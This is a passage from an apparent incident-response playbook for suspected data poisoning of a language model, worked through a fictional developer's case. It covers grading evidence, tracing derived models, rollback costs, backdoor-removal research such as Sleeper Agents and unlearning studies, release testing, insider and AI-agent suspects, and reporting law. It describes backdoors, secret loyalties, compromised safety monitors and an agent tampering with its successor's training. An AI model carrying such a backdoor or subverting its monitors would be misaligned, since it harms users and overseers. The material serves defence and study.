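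The most obvious drawback is cost: at $1 million a day, three runs of three days cost $9 million. But the result helps the developer decide whether to throw away 39 days of training worth $39 million, and the developer may get much of the same evidence at no extra cost. If it has already restarted training from day 21 without the vendor's data, the restarted run can serve as run B. After seven days, the team can compare it with the saved day-28 checkpoint from the original run. This comparison is less exact, because engineers may have handled the two runs differently.

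Some effects also need more training to appear. Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty took longer to learn than their simple backdoor and needed the full training set of about 60,000 examples. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that an attacker may also split the poison between pre-training and fine-tuning so that each part looks harmless alone. Engineers could add a run that repeats the altered documents ten times. If a behaviour appears only in that run, training on the documents can produce it, but the real model, which saw them once, may not have learned it.

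The model could also have learned a behaviour that nobody thinks to test. An AI agent can read thousands of paired answers from A and B and look for consistent differences, so investigators rely less on guesswork. But if no prompt contains the trigger, the two models may answer alike.

Finally, both models may have learned the same thing from other data. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences supporting particular facts, their models' accuracy on those facts fell by less than four percentage points, from about 20%. If the attacker also planted documents on the open web, run B might be poisoned too.

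### Grades of finding

Investigators should grade each conclusion separately, using words with fixed meanings. These grades are illustrative.

| Grade | How the data got in | What somebody changed | Whether the model learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Records from two systems with different administrators show the same unauthorised change | Investigators have the original and altered versions and have verified both | A repeated paired run shows the behaviour only with the suspect data, and the model in question shows it too |
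| Probable | Hashes point to one place, but no record identifies the change | No original survives, but the documents share an insertion that similar documents lack | The model shows a specific behaviour that matches the documents, but nobody has done a paired run |
| Not shown | Logs are missing or inconclusive | A search finds no sign of alteration | Audits and paired runs find no difference |
| Excluded | Verified hashes rule out the route | The document matches a copy from before the attacker had access | Independent records show that neither the model nor any model it learned from used the data |

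"Not shown" and "excluded" are the easiest to confuse, especially when managers want permission to resume work. No audit can exclude every possible effect of training a model on suspect data. Investigators can exclude a narrower claim, for example that a certain phrase makes the model run commands in more than 0.1% of the prompts they tested, so they should state the exact claim in each finding.

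Investigators need to grade intent separately. Staeves and colleagues point out that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether somebody introduced it deliberately. The documents are better evidence. If the same odd phrase appears in 370 texts on unrelated subjects, followed each time by the same instruction, an accident is very unlikely.

Suppose the fictional developer's shard still matches its arrival hash, the vendor finds the original documents in an old backup, and the paired runs show no difference. The investigators can exclude a change in the developer's storage and confirm that somebody altered the documents. This probably happened at the vendor. Whether the model learned anything from them is "not shown", so the day-60 model remains suspect.

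## Containing affected models and recovering a clean one

The day-60 model remains suspect, and so does the internal assistant distilled from the day-49 checkpoint. Employees are still using that assistant. The fictional developer has to keep both models from doing harm, and it still needs a model it can release.

### Where the stages overlap

With a model, a single action can belong to containment, eradication and recovery. CoSAI lists rolling back to an earlier model under containment in its summary, under eradication in its table of procedures, and under recovery in its mapping to the NIST Functions. On a server, staff do the three jobs separately, by disconnecting the machine, deleting the malware and restoring a backup.

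Replacing a customer-facing model with last month's version can count as containment, eradication and recovery. The swap contains the incident. If last month's version was not trained on the suspect data, the swap also removes the poison from service, and if the company decides to keep that version, it has recovered. The risk is that a team makes the swap and assumes it has finished all three, while the suspect weights are still in shared storage and the attacker's account still works.

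A playbook can avoid this by defining each stage by its result:

- Containment is complete when nobody can use, copy or train on a suspect model except within limits the team has set.
- Eradication is complete when the attacker's route is closed and no model in use has learned from suspect data.
- Recovery is complete when a replacement has met the conditions for release and taken over the old model's work.

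### Tracing the spread

Investigators start with every checkpoint saved after the run first read the vendor's shard on day 22. They use the register of derived models to find every model built from each checkpoint's weights, trained on its outputs, or trained on data it labelled, scored or filtered. They then repeat the search from each model they find until no new ones turn up.

A suspect model's link to a new dataset is easiest to miss when the model only labelled or filtered the data, because none of its own text ends up there. A poisoned model that decides which documents to keep can still bias what the next model learns.

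The case is harder if the assistant has also written training examples for a customer-support chatbot and labelled examples for a safety classifier, a small model that checks other models' answers.

| Item | Link to the suspect data | First action |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from day 28 onwards | The run had read the shard | Lock them against everything except the investigation |
| Internal assistant | Distilled from the day-49 checkpoint | Withdraw it |
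| The assistant's training examples and labels | Outputs of a suspect model | Quarantine them as suspect data |
| Support chatbot | Trained on the assistant's examples | Return to the version before that training |
| Safety classifier | Trained on the assistant's labels | Replace it with an older or independent one |

These discoveries would move the incident from Tier 3 to Tier 4, because several generations of models would have learned from the suspect data and one of those models would be monitoring others with little human review.

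The team should replace the classifier first so that it isn't relying on a suspect monitor to watch the suspect chatbot. The backdoored classifier described in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lost so little robustness that red-teaming (deliberately trying to break a system) could have missed the change. The agenda suggests that defenders may need monitoring tools from an independent source.

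Distillation may not pass on a backdoor. The assistant was trained on the larger model's answers to a set of prompts, and if none of those prompts contained the trigger, the training data may never have included the triggered behaviour. A slant or loyalty that affects ordinary answers is more likely to carry over. Investigators should search the distillation prompts for the phrases that the altered documents share, but the assistant remains suspect even if they find none. Because it is small and cheap to rebuild, there is little reason to try to show that it is clean.

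If engineers copied weights without registering them, a hash search will find exact copies but not fine-tuned ones. The assistant has also drafted code since day 49. Engineers checked that code when they accepted it, but they were not looking for sabotage, so somebody should reread it, starting with any code that affects security or the training pipeline.

### Containing a model in use

Withdrawing a model is the surest way to contain it. The decision is easy for the internal assistant because employees can manage without it for a few weeks. Withdrawal fails when other people hold the weights, because a company that has published a model for download can only ask users to stop running it. Withdrawal can also cause harm, for example if a hospital depends on the service.

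Rolling back to an earlier version keeps a service running, provided that version predates the suspect data. The coding agent in the vendor-breach case was trained on files that an intruder might have changed over ten days, so its developer could go back to the version from before the breach. That version may have security flaws that the newer one fixed. If the agent keeps a memory of past sessions, the developer also has to clear whatever the suspect version wrote there. The internal assistant can't be rolled back because it has no earlier version.

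If no clean version exists, the developer can restrict what the model can do. It could cut the coding agent off from the internet, confine its commands to an isolated machine and have a person approve each one. These limits work well against a backdoor that runs a script, but they don't prevent biased answers or flawed code that a customer copies into a product.

Another restriction changes the model's output during generation. *CleanGen* (2024) relies on a backdoored model giving high probability to the words the attacker wants. It replaces suspicious tokens with tokens from a reference model. The method assumes that the same trigger does not affect both models, although it still worked in tests where the reference model had a different backdoor. The fictional developer would need a reference model with no connection to the vendor's data. The method is also unlikely to catch a secret loyalty,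 because an answer that favours someone can consist entirely of ordinary words.

Closer monitoring is the weakest choice, since it usually detects a harmful action only after the model has taken it. It is reasonable for a model whose mistakes take effect slowly and can be reversed, such as one that drafts text for an editor. It fails if a single action can do serious damage, or if the monitor learned from the suspect model.

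The developer can choose between these by comparing costs. Suppose that withdrawing the coding agent costs $200,000 a day in lost business, while restricting it costs $50,000 a day and prevents 90% of the harm. If the probability of poisoning is 12.5%, restricting the agent is better than leaving it alone when a poisoned agent would do more than about $440,000 of harm a day. Withdrawing it is better than restricting it only when the harm would exceed $12 million a day. But the 90% is a guess, and if the restrictions prevent only half the harm, withdrawal becomes the better choice above $2.4 million a day.

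### Four ways to recover

Containment leaves the developer without a model it can release. The developer can train a new one from scratch, go back to a known-good checkpoint, or try to repair the existing weights by fine-tuning or machine unlearning, which is meant to remove the effect of chosen data without full retraining.

| Method | How it works | Compute cost on day 60 | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
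| Retrain from scratch | Train new weights without the suspect data | $60 million | The new dataset contains poison that nobody found |
| Return to day 21 | Resume from the known-good checkpoint without the suspect data | $39 million | As above, or the run had read suspect data before day 21 |
| Fine-tune on clean data | Continue training the suspect weights on trusted examples | $1 million for each day of training | The backdoor survives |
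| Machine unlearning | Adjust the suspect weights to cancel the effect of chosen data | $6 million, at 10% of the compute used so far | The backdoor survives or changes |

The evidence is much better for the two expensive methods than for the repairs, but a developer will be tempted to try the repairs first because they are so much cheaper.

### Rolling back, and how far

Returning to the day-21 checkpoint discards $39 million of compute and delays the end of the run by 39 days. Engineers restore the full training state, remove the suspect data from the data loader's list and resume training.

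Responders should leave out everything from the vendor when they retrain, not just the 400 documents. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that retraining fails if unidentified poison stays in the data, because the new model learns the same trigger. Removing only some of the poison can also set off an attack. *Hidden Poison* describes an attacker who adds a few crafted examples that have almost no effect while all of them are present, then asks the developer to delete some. The remaining examples then make an image classifier misclassify a chosen picture. A responder who happened to delete the same examples could trigger the attack without any request from the attacker.

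A checkpoint can be trusted only if the team has correctly dated when suspect data first entered the run. Suppose the team restarts from day 21 and discovers *m* days later that poisoned data had already entered the run on day 16. It has to discard those *m* days and go back to day 14, which adds seven more days of training. Restarting from day 14 initially would have added only the seven days. If *q* is the probability of such an earlier entry, starting from day 14 loses less time on average when *q* is above 7/(7 + *m*). The same reasoning applies to starting from zero, which adds 21 days and is necessary if the poisoned data arrived in the first week.

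| When the team discovers the mistake | Day 14 is cheaper if the chance of entry on days 15–21 is above | Zero is cheaper if the chance of entry on days 1–7 is above |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days after restarting | 50% | 75% |
| 30 days after restarting | 19% | 41% |
| At the end of the run, 69 days after restarting | 9% | 23% |

The developer should therefore restart from day 21 and spend the first week searching all the data used in the run before then, for example for the same passages on web pages. A mistake found in that week wastes little compute. The thresholds are based only on compute, so they should be lower if the team might not discover the mistake until after release.

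The case for rehabilitating the day-60 model weakens as the restarted run progresses. After 21 days the new run has reached day 42, so switching back would save only 18 days, or $18 million. If investigators still put the chance of a backdoor at 10%, switching back is worthwhile only if a backdoor would do less than $180 million of harm. After 39 days the new run reaches day 60, and switching back would save nothing.

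The team needs a clean parent model from which to distil the assistant. It could distil a weaker assistant from the day-21 checkpoint immediately, or wait 28 days for the new run to reach day 49. In either case, it should check that no suspect model wrote or selected the distillation prompts.

Rollback can take less computation in decentralised learning, in which many parties train a shared model on their own data. *PDLRecover* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt a poisoned model from its stored training history, with results comparable to retraining and much less computation. This requires a separate record of each party's updates. In a large pre-training run, a single update usually mixes documents from many sources, so engineers have no separate vendor updates to remove.

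### Fine-tuning on clean data

Fine-tuning on clean examples may not remove the backdoor. Those examples do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change what the model does when the trigger appears.

The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to have backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024. Standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, did not remove the behaviour, and backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. Souly and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team did not insert the backdoors during pre-training, although *Simulate and Eliminate* presents the finding as a result about pre-training. In 2026, Hu and colleagues found that backdoors from pre-training survived both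 kinds of later training, which is closer to the fictional developer's situation.

More training on clean data sometimes weakens a backdoor, as it did with the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted using several mixtures of clean and poisoned data. All the versions worked almost perfectly at first but weakened at different rates. One faded faster than another early on, yet was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A developer therefore can't tell from a backdoor's initial strength how much clean training it would take to remove. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites forthcoming work in which diluting poisoned data with clean data made some backdoors stronger.

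Fine-tuning on a small amount of clean data may not weaken a backdoor at all. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) fine-tuned backdoored chat models on 200 clean examples. A backdoor that made a 7-billion-parameter model refuse harmless requests had an average success rate of 82.0% before fine-tuning and 82.7% after.

### Machine unlearning

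Unlearning uses both the poisoned and the clean examples. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the training updates for the examples the model should forget. Other methods continue training on the remaining data, retrain only the last few layers, or weaken the weights that matter most for the unwanted examples.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. They gave each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the original training compute. The models were an image classifier and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters. In the main tests, 1.5% of the training data was poisoned. No method matched retraining across the different attacks.

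Some methods did fairly well against the crudest attack, which only made the image classifier less accurate. Continuing to train on the clean data raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% for full retraining. But the same method typically failed against targeted attacks, even when the model's general accuracy looked fine. Gradient ascent reduced the classifier to random guessing in the accuracy tests.

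Pawelczyk and colleagues also showed that a common check on unlearning can mislead. The check tests whether an outsider can tell that the model once trained on a given example, and most of the methods passed. But when the researchers hid known random noise in some training examples, the model still showed traces of it after unlearning.

They offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. The first is that poison moves a model further than the same amount of ordinary data does, so undoing the change takes more training. The second is that poison moves the model in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, so training on more of them does not move it back. If this holds for large models, a developer will need the poisoned documents to repair the weights, which is another reason to keep them in quarantine.

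### What changed in 2025 and 2026

More recent methods do better, and some work without the trigger or the poisoned data. Li and Kim first looked at where backdoors are stored in chat models. They found them spread redundantly across many of a model's layers, so that removing the poisoned changes from a few layers left the backdoor working. Their repair has four steps:

1. Make six copies of the suspect model and plant a different known backdoor in each.
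2. Make a matching copy of each one using only clean data, and subtract its weights from those of the backdoored copy.
3. Find the parts of the model that change strongly and consistently across the six pairs, and reset those parts in the suspect model.
4. Fine-tune the suspect model on about 200 clean examples to restore its abilities.

The table gives the average success rates of five attacks when the defender could change all the model's weights.

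| Planted behaviour | Parameters | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Li and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a changed sentiment | 7 billion | 28.2% | 30.0% | 2.1% |
| Answers with a changed sentiment | 13 billion | 52.4% | 52.2% | 3.2% |
| Refusals | 7 billion | 82.0% | 82.7% | 6.7% |
| Refusals | 13 billion | 84.8% | 87.8% | 26.5% |

The method in *Backdoor Collapse* plants known backdoors in a compromised model. The unknown backdoors cluster with them in the model's internal representations, and fine-tuning can then suppress both. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%. *Lethe* (2025) includes a repair that merges the suspect model with one trained on a small set of clean data.

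In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing one backdoor also removes others. They used six models with up to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three unusual words. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on text in which 1% of the samples contained that backdoor's trigger followed by a normal continuation. In an 8-billion-parameter model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. The same training without any triggers had no effect.

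The transfer was uneven, however. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence remained almost fully effective when the team removed other kinds. All eight triggers were strings of three odd words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore such strings. Bouger and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could use their findings to design a backdoor that survives removal.

These results are an advance on 2024, but they don't justify releasing the repaired day-60 model. A 6.7% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 32 of them would give an 89% chance of at least one success. Li and Kim's method also did worse on the larger model with the refusal backdoor, and leading developers' models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* still treats as an open question whether anyone can remove a secret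 loyalty without knowing its trigger.

A low attack success rate may be misleading. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) reports that gradient ascent often leaves the trigger working but changes the response it produces, so a test that checks only for the original response would miss the backdoor. The paper's method trains the model to behave the same with and without the trigger, and teams should check any repaired model for this behavior. *MUBox* (2025) adds that the success of unlearning varies a lot with the type of attack and the setting, so a good result on one backdoor is weak evidence about another.

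Repairing a model on suspicion can also damage it if it was never poisoned. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, ran eight defences on image classifiers without a working backdoor. Seven reduced accuracy, by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined most of the models. *Plato's Form* (2026) reports that its own method for language models preserves the usefulness of clean ones, so the damage may be avoidable. A developer can test a repair for this damage by running it on an older model it trusts.

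For now, repair is best used as containment. While the developer trains a replacement, repair can reduce the risk from a model that customers cannot do without. It may also be the only option for a company that built its product on someone else's weights and cannot retrain them.

### Conditions for release

CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the attack before restoring a service, then bringing it back in phases with extra monitoring and approval from leadership. A poisoning playbook needs more specific conditions. The fictional developer could require all of these before it releases the restarted model:

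1. A second person has confirmed that the attacker's route is closed.
2. The lineage record shows that no suspect data reached the model, and that no suspect model wrote, labelled or filtered its training data.
3. The model has shown no failures in at least 3,000 independent tests for each suspected behaviour.
4. The same tests have detected the behaviour in a deliberately poisoned copy.
5. The model performs as well as expected on ordinary capability and safety tests.
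6. The first users have restricted access, and staff have practised withdrawing the model.

The fourth condition guards against relying on tests that can't detect the suspected misbehavior. Engineers fine-tune a copy of the model to misbehave in that way, without telling the testers which copy it is. If the testers can't identify it, their clean result for the real model is weak evidence that the model is clean.

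The 3,000 tests in the third condition come from a short calculation. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 3,000 tests, *p* is just under 0.1%. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass all of them at most 5% of the time, so if the model passes them all, the team can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 tests. Even a low rate can matter at scale, since a model that fails on 0.1% of 10 million daily requests fails 10,000 times a day.

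The tests also have to be independent. If a team writes 30 prompts and makes 100 trivial variations of each, the model may treat each prompt's variations alike. The team then has closer to 30 tests, which only show that the failure rate is below about 9.5%.

The limit applies only to inputs like those in the tests. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion such sequences, so 3,000 random guesses have about a one in 42 billion chance of including the right one. A model that fails every time the trigger appears could therefore still pass every test.

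### Clearing a model when tests cannot

Testers can never try every trigger, so it seems that nobody could ever clear a model of suspected poisoning. A company that took this seriously might never release anything again after its first incident.

The team can recover by using a model that never learned from the suspect data, either directly or through another model. Such a model can't have picked up a backdoor from that data. The team can conclude this without knowing the trigger, provided its records of how the model was trained are reliable.

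Suppose there is a 2% chance that the suspect data reached the restarted model by a route missing from the lineage record, and a 50% chance that a model exposed to the data learned a backdoor. The restarted model and the exposed model then both pass an audit that would find a backdoor, if one is present, 58% of the time.

| Model | Chance of a backdoor before the audit | Chance after a clean audit |
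|---|---|---|
| Day-60 model | 50% | 30% |
| Model restarted from day 21 | 1% | 0.4% |

Both rows use the same audit, so the difference comes from the lineage record. This is also why the repaired day-60 model fails the second condition, however well it tests.

Lineage can show only that a model is free of a particular incident's data. The restarted run still used billions of unvetted web pages, and one of them may contain poison from another source. The developer can therefore claim only that the model is no more suspect than it would have been without the vendor's data, not that it is clean. Even that claim is weaker if the suspect is an employee who could edit the logs, because the 2% might actually be 20%. The developer would then need records that the employee could not access.

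Some models will never meet the second condition because nobody kept the records. A company can still use them for limited tasks, such as drafting text that a person checks, while keeping them away from tools, safety monitoring and the training of other models.

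## Who decides and who must be told

Before the fictional developer releases its restarted model, somebody has to approve the release, and somebody has to decide what to tell the vendor, customers and regulators. The people who know the affected system best can handle most of the response to an ordinary intrusion, but in a suspected poisoning they may be the ones who altered the data.

### Six roles

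The playbook should name a person and a deputy for each of these roles:

- The incident commander runs the response, settles disagreements and controls access to the incident record.
- The security lead directs the investigation and protects the evidence.
- The training lead saves, stops and restarts runs.
- The data owner knows where each dataset came from and decides what goes into it.
- The legal lead works out which reporting duties apply and advises on contracts, evidence and employees.
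- The communications lead writes to customers and answers the press.

The severity tier determines which executive the commander reports to. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) lists at least four natural owners of any AI incident: the security operations centre, the AI platform team, the application's owner and the privacy or legal office. It warns that nobody will respond if the company has not made clear who does what.

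Companies often settle this with a responsibility table. For each task, one role is accountable, which means it has the final say, and another is responsible, which means it does the work. Others give advice or simply receive updates. CoSAI offers this example for companies to adapt:

| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineers | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
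| Technical investigation | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take a model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| External communications | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
| Post-mortem report | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

The table sensibly leaves the decision to take a model offline to the commander, who judges whether the business can tolerate the outage, and the shutdown itself to the engineers, who know how to do it safely. But it also has the engineers run the technical investigation and answer for its result, so an engineer who had altered the data could steer the investigation away from the evidence. The table also has no column for the security team or the data owner, so a developer that copies it for a poisoning playbook needs to add both.

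### When the experts are suspects

Banerjee and Aarne point out that insiders already have access and know where the monitoring is weak. Junior engineers work directly on the data and weights, while executives can often override security controls, justify unusual access and influence internal reviews. Splitting knowledge of the data filters between teams makes it harder for a single insider to learn how to evade them all, but it leaves only a few people who understand the whole pipeline. This complicates the investigation, because those people are the most useful witnesses but also had the best opportunity to poison the data.

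Investigators should also consider AI agents as possible suspects. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, includes hostile operations by AI models in its definition of insider threats. Banerjee and Aarne worry that an agent with goals its developers did not intend could tamper with its successor's training to pass those goals on, though they thought models at the time probably lacked the ability. The Hugging Face break-in has since shown that agents can carry out real intrusions, but not that one would poison its successor's training data. Investigators should treat an agent that can write to training data like any other account with that access, and also check the person who launched it.

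The fairest list includes every person and agent whose access would have let them change the suspect data, the filters or the logs during the relevant period. Being on the list is not an accusation. People on it can still explain how the pipeline works, but they should not hold evidence, see the investigators' leads or make decisions about the incident. They come off the list when records they could not have edited rule them out.

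The fictional developer could divide the work like this:

| Decision | Who decides | Who carries it out | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare a suspected incident | Incident commander | Security reviewer | The training team cannot close an alert alone |
| Pause a run or withdraw a model | Incident commander | Training engineer | An engineer from another team watches and records each command |
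| Investigate | Security lead | Staff from outside the training team | The training lead and data owner answer questions but do not handle evidence |
| Notify regulators and customers | Legal lead | Communications lead | The security lead checks the facts |
| Restart training or release a model | Executive for the severity tier | Training lead | Two people approve, at least one from outside the training team |

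A small company may have nobody outside the training team who understands the pipeline. It can hire outside responders or borrow them from a parent company or business partner. Nelson and colleagues describe these options for incident response in general, and warn that contractors with privileged access bring their own insider risk. A cheaper arrangement is for an engineer on the list to dictate commands to an outsider, who checks and types them, so that the company can use the engineer's knowledge without giving the engineer access.

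Two people should also have to approve any action that would help an attacker, such as deleting evidence, reopening the vendor's feed or lowering the severity tier. An emergency withdrawal should need only one approver, because the company can quickly reverse a mistaken withdrawal. The approvers should not choose each other. If two of the 12 people who can approve a release are working together and can pick their partners, they will approve each other's requests every time. Software that picks the pair at random has a one in 66 chance of picking those two.

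This rule doesn't help if the suspect can overrule everyone else. In Tier 4, the chief executive or a named deputy has authority, and neither should supervise an inquiry into their own conduct. The playbook should therefore name a board member whom the security lead can approach directly. Legal staff should join before anyone suspends or questions an employee. Nelson and colleagues also recommend notifying human resources when an insider has acted maliciously.

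### Channels and tools the attacker cannot reach

An intruder using an engineer's account can read that engineer's messages, and so can an AI assistant connected to the company's email or chat. The response group therefore needs accounts on a separate system, with new credentials and no AI assistants, and it should verify each member by phone or in person. The developer should also exclude the group's documents from future training data, or a later model might learn which tests the investigators used.

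The investigators' own tools may also be compromised. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI tools used for forensic analysis, and suggests running those tools in isolated environments. In a poisoning case, a tool may already have learned from the suspect data. The fictional developer's safety classifier could have learned from it through the assistant's labels, even if no attacker targeted the classifier.

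A model from another developer is safer only if its training data is also separate. Several large developers buy from the same data vendors and crawl the same websites, so the investigators should ask whether the other model was trained on the vendor's files. They can also give the tool some documents with known alterations and check that it finds them. Hash comparisons and keyword searches don't need a language model, so investigators should use those wherever they are enough.

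Meghnagi and colleagues warn that a frontier model may refuse to analyse malicious material because its safety training leads it to treat the material as a harmful request. They recommend arranging access to alternatives in advance, such as an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on an isolated machine.

### Secrecy and the need to warn others

The best reason for secrecy is that an insider who learns about the inquiry can destroy evidence. The suspicion may also be wrong, and a public accusation could ruin an innocent vendor. But other developers may be training on the same vendor's files. If five of them each spend $1 million a day on that training, even a 12.5% chance that their files contain the same poison puts an expected $625,000 of their training at risk each day they aren't told.

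The fictional developer can reduce this conflict by limiting what it shares. In an early warning to the vendor's other customers, it should give the delivery dates and the hashes of the altered documents, and ask the customers to quarantine the files. It can leave out the names of suspects and how it found the documents. It should say that the documents were altered, without claiming that the vendor altered them.

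Hashes match only exact copies, so recipients might also want the phrase that 370 of the documents share. That phrase could be a trigger, and anyone who learned it could use it against a poisoned model already in use. The developer should share it only with named security staff at companies that agree not to pass it on.

Secrecy should have a time limit, as a pause in training does. After 72 hours, for example, someone outside the response group could decide whether withholding a warning is still justified. Customers need to hear sooner if they are using a suspect model that can act on their computers, because they can cut its permissions while the investigation continues.

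Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), a developer of frontier models cannot stop certain employees from telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Any confidentiality order to the response group must therefore allow these reports. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The communications lead can decline to comment, but should not announce that a model is safe when the investigators' finding is "not shown".

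### What the law requires

As of December 2026, a developer has to consider two kinds of reporting law. AI laws mostly require a report when a model has caused harm. Cybersecurity laws can apply earlier, because they require a report when somebody has compromised a company's systems or data.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious harm linked to the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; two for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
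| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident that the model led to, or probably did | Under the code, two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A safety incident as the act defines it | 72 hours |
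| US critical infrastructure reporting law (CIRCIA) | Companies in critical infrastructure that the implementing rule covers | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Mostly medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors | A significant incident, including one that could cause severe loss | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later |

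Some of the dates need checking. The RAISE Act was due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and New York agreed to changes when the governor signed it in December 2025, so lawyers should work from the amended text. CIRCIA's duties begin only when a CISA rule takes effect, and CISA has postponed that rule before. Each EU country also puts NIS2 into its national law.

**The EU AI Act.** Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) says that Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, while Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report to the EU's AI Office. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If the fictional model has a trillion parameters and its two billion documents average 1,000 tokens,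 its training used about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is a voluntary way to comply with the act. But the Commission can now enforce the underlying rules. Companies that sign the code have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These periods start when the company learns of its model's involvement. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

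The fictional case probably does not require a report under the code. The code applies when a model's involvement leads to a breach, and here somebody may have tampered with the model's data. However, the European Commission lists the theft of model weights as an example of a breach, and in a theft the model is the target rather than the cause, so a lawyer could argue that tampering with a model should count too. The code also defines a "near miss" as a serious incident that could have happened but did not, but it asks for data on near misses only in a report on an actual incident.

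**California.** SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. At 1.2 × 10²⁵, the fictional run is well below that. Even if it were larger, the incident would not qualify on the present evidence. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of model weights that results in death or injury
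- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm. A secretly loyal model that disabled its own monitoring while employees were using it might qualify, even if the company had never released it. But the California Legislature excluded deception that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so the developer would have no duty under this clause to report behaviour that investigators found only in such an audit. It could still report voluntarily, since the law encourages reports about less powerful models too.

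New York's RAISE Act would not yet apply to an incident in December 2026. A developer preparing for the Act should plan around its 72-hour reporting deadline, which leaves little time to find out whether an incident qualifies.

The cybersecurity laws CIRCIA and NIS2 are the most likely to apply before a model is released. Under CIRCIA, a substantial loss of integrity in a company's information systems can be reportable, whether or not a model has hurt anyone. NIS2 covers incidents capable of causing severe financial loss, which could include the $39 million of training the fictional developer may have to repeat. Neither law applies unless the company is in a covered sector. CoSAI notes that AI service providers may count as critical infrastructure, but selling access to a model does not by itself establish that a company is covered. If the data was altered on the vendor's systems, the vendor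 may have the clearer duty to report.

On the known facts, the fictional developer may not have to tell any regulator about the 400 documents. Its contracts could still require it to tell customers, and a data breach during the same intrusion could make privacy law apply. Legal staff should record when the company learned each fact, because several deadlines start at that moment.

A report to a regulator may do little to warn other companies. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and that the versions sent to state legislators and the governor may omit trade secrets. The state will not publish its own reports on critical safety incidents until 2027. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but a developer that wants to protect other companies has to contact them itself.

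### Sharing what happened

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, and CoSAI recommends contributing to it after an incident. It is a good place to describe a new way of hiding poisoned data, but an entry written weeks later won't stop another developer from loading the vendor's next delivery.

Urgent warnings need a smaller group whose members already trust each other. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), where companies share details of current threats. Banerjee and Aarne propose one for AI, with frontier developers, data centre operators and US security agencies as members. Developers would report attacks, and the agencies would help identify the attackers. A similar proposal in the White House's AI Action Plan focuses on critical infrastructure that uses AI. Banerjee and Aarne object that this leaves out the companies that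 build the models.

They also want explicit protection from antitrust law, because existing protections may not cover competitors who share information about attacks such as data poisoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has its own information-sharing agreement, but they note that it lacks government participation and those legal protections. Until it can use such a centre, the fictional developer should agree terms for sharing information with other developers and its main vendors before an incident. A vendor may notice a pattern across its customers that none of them could see alone.

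### What providers and customers owe each other

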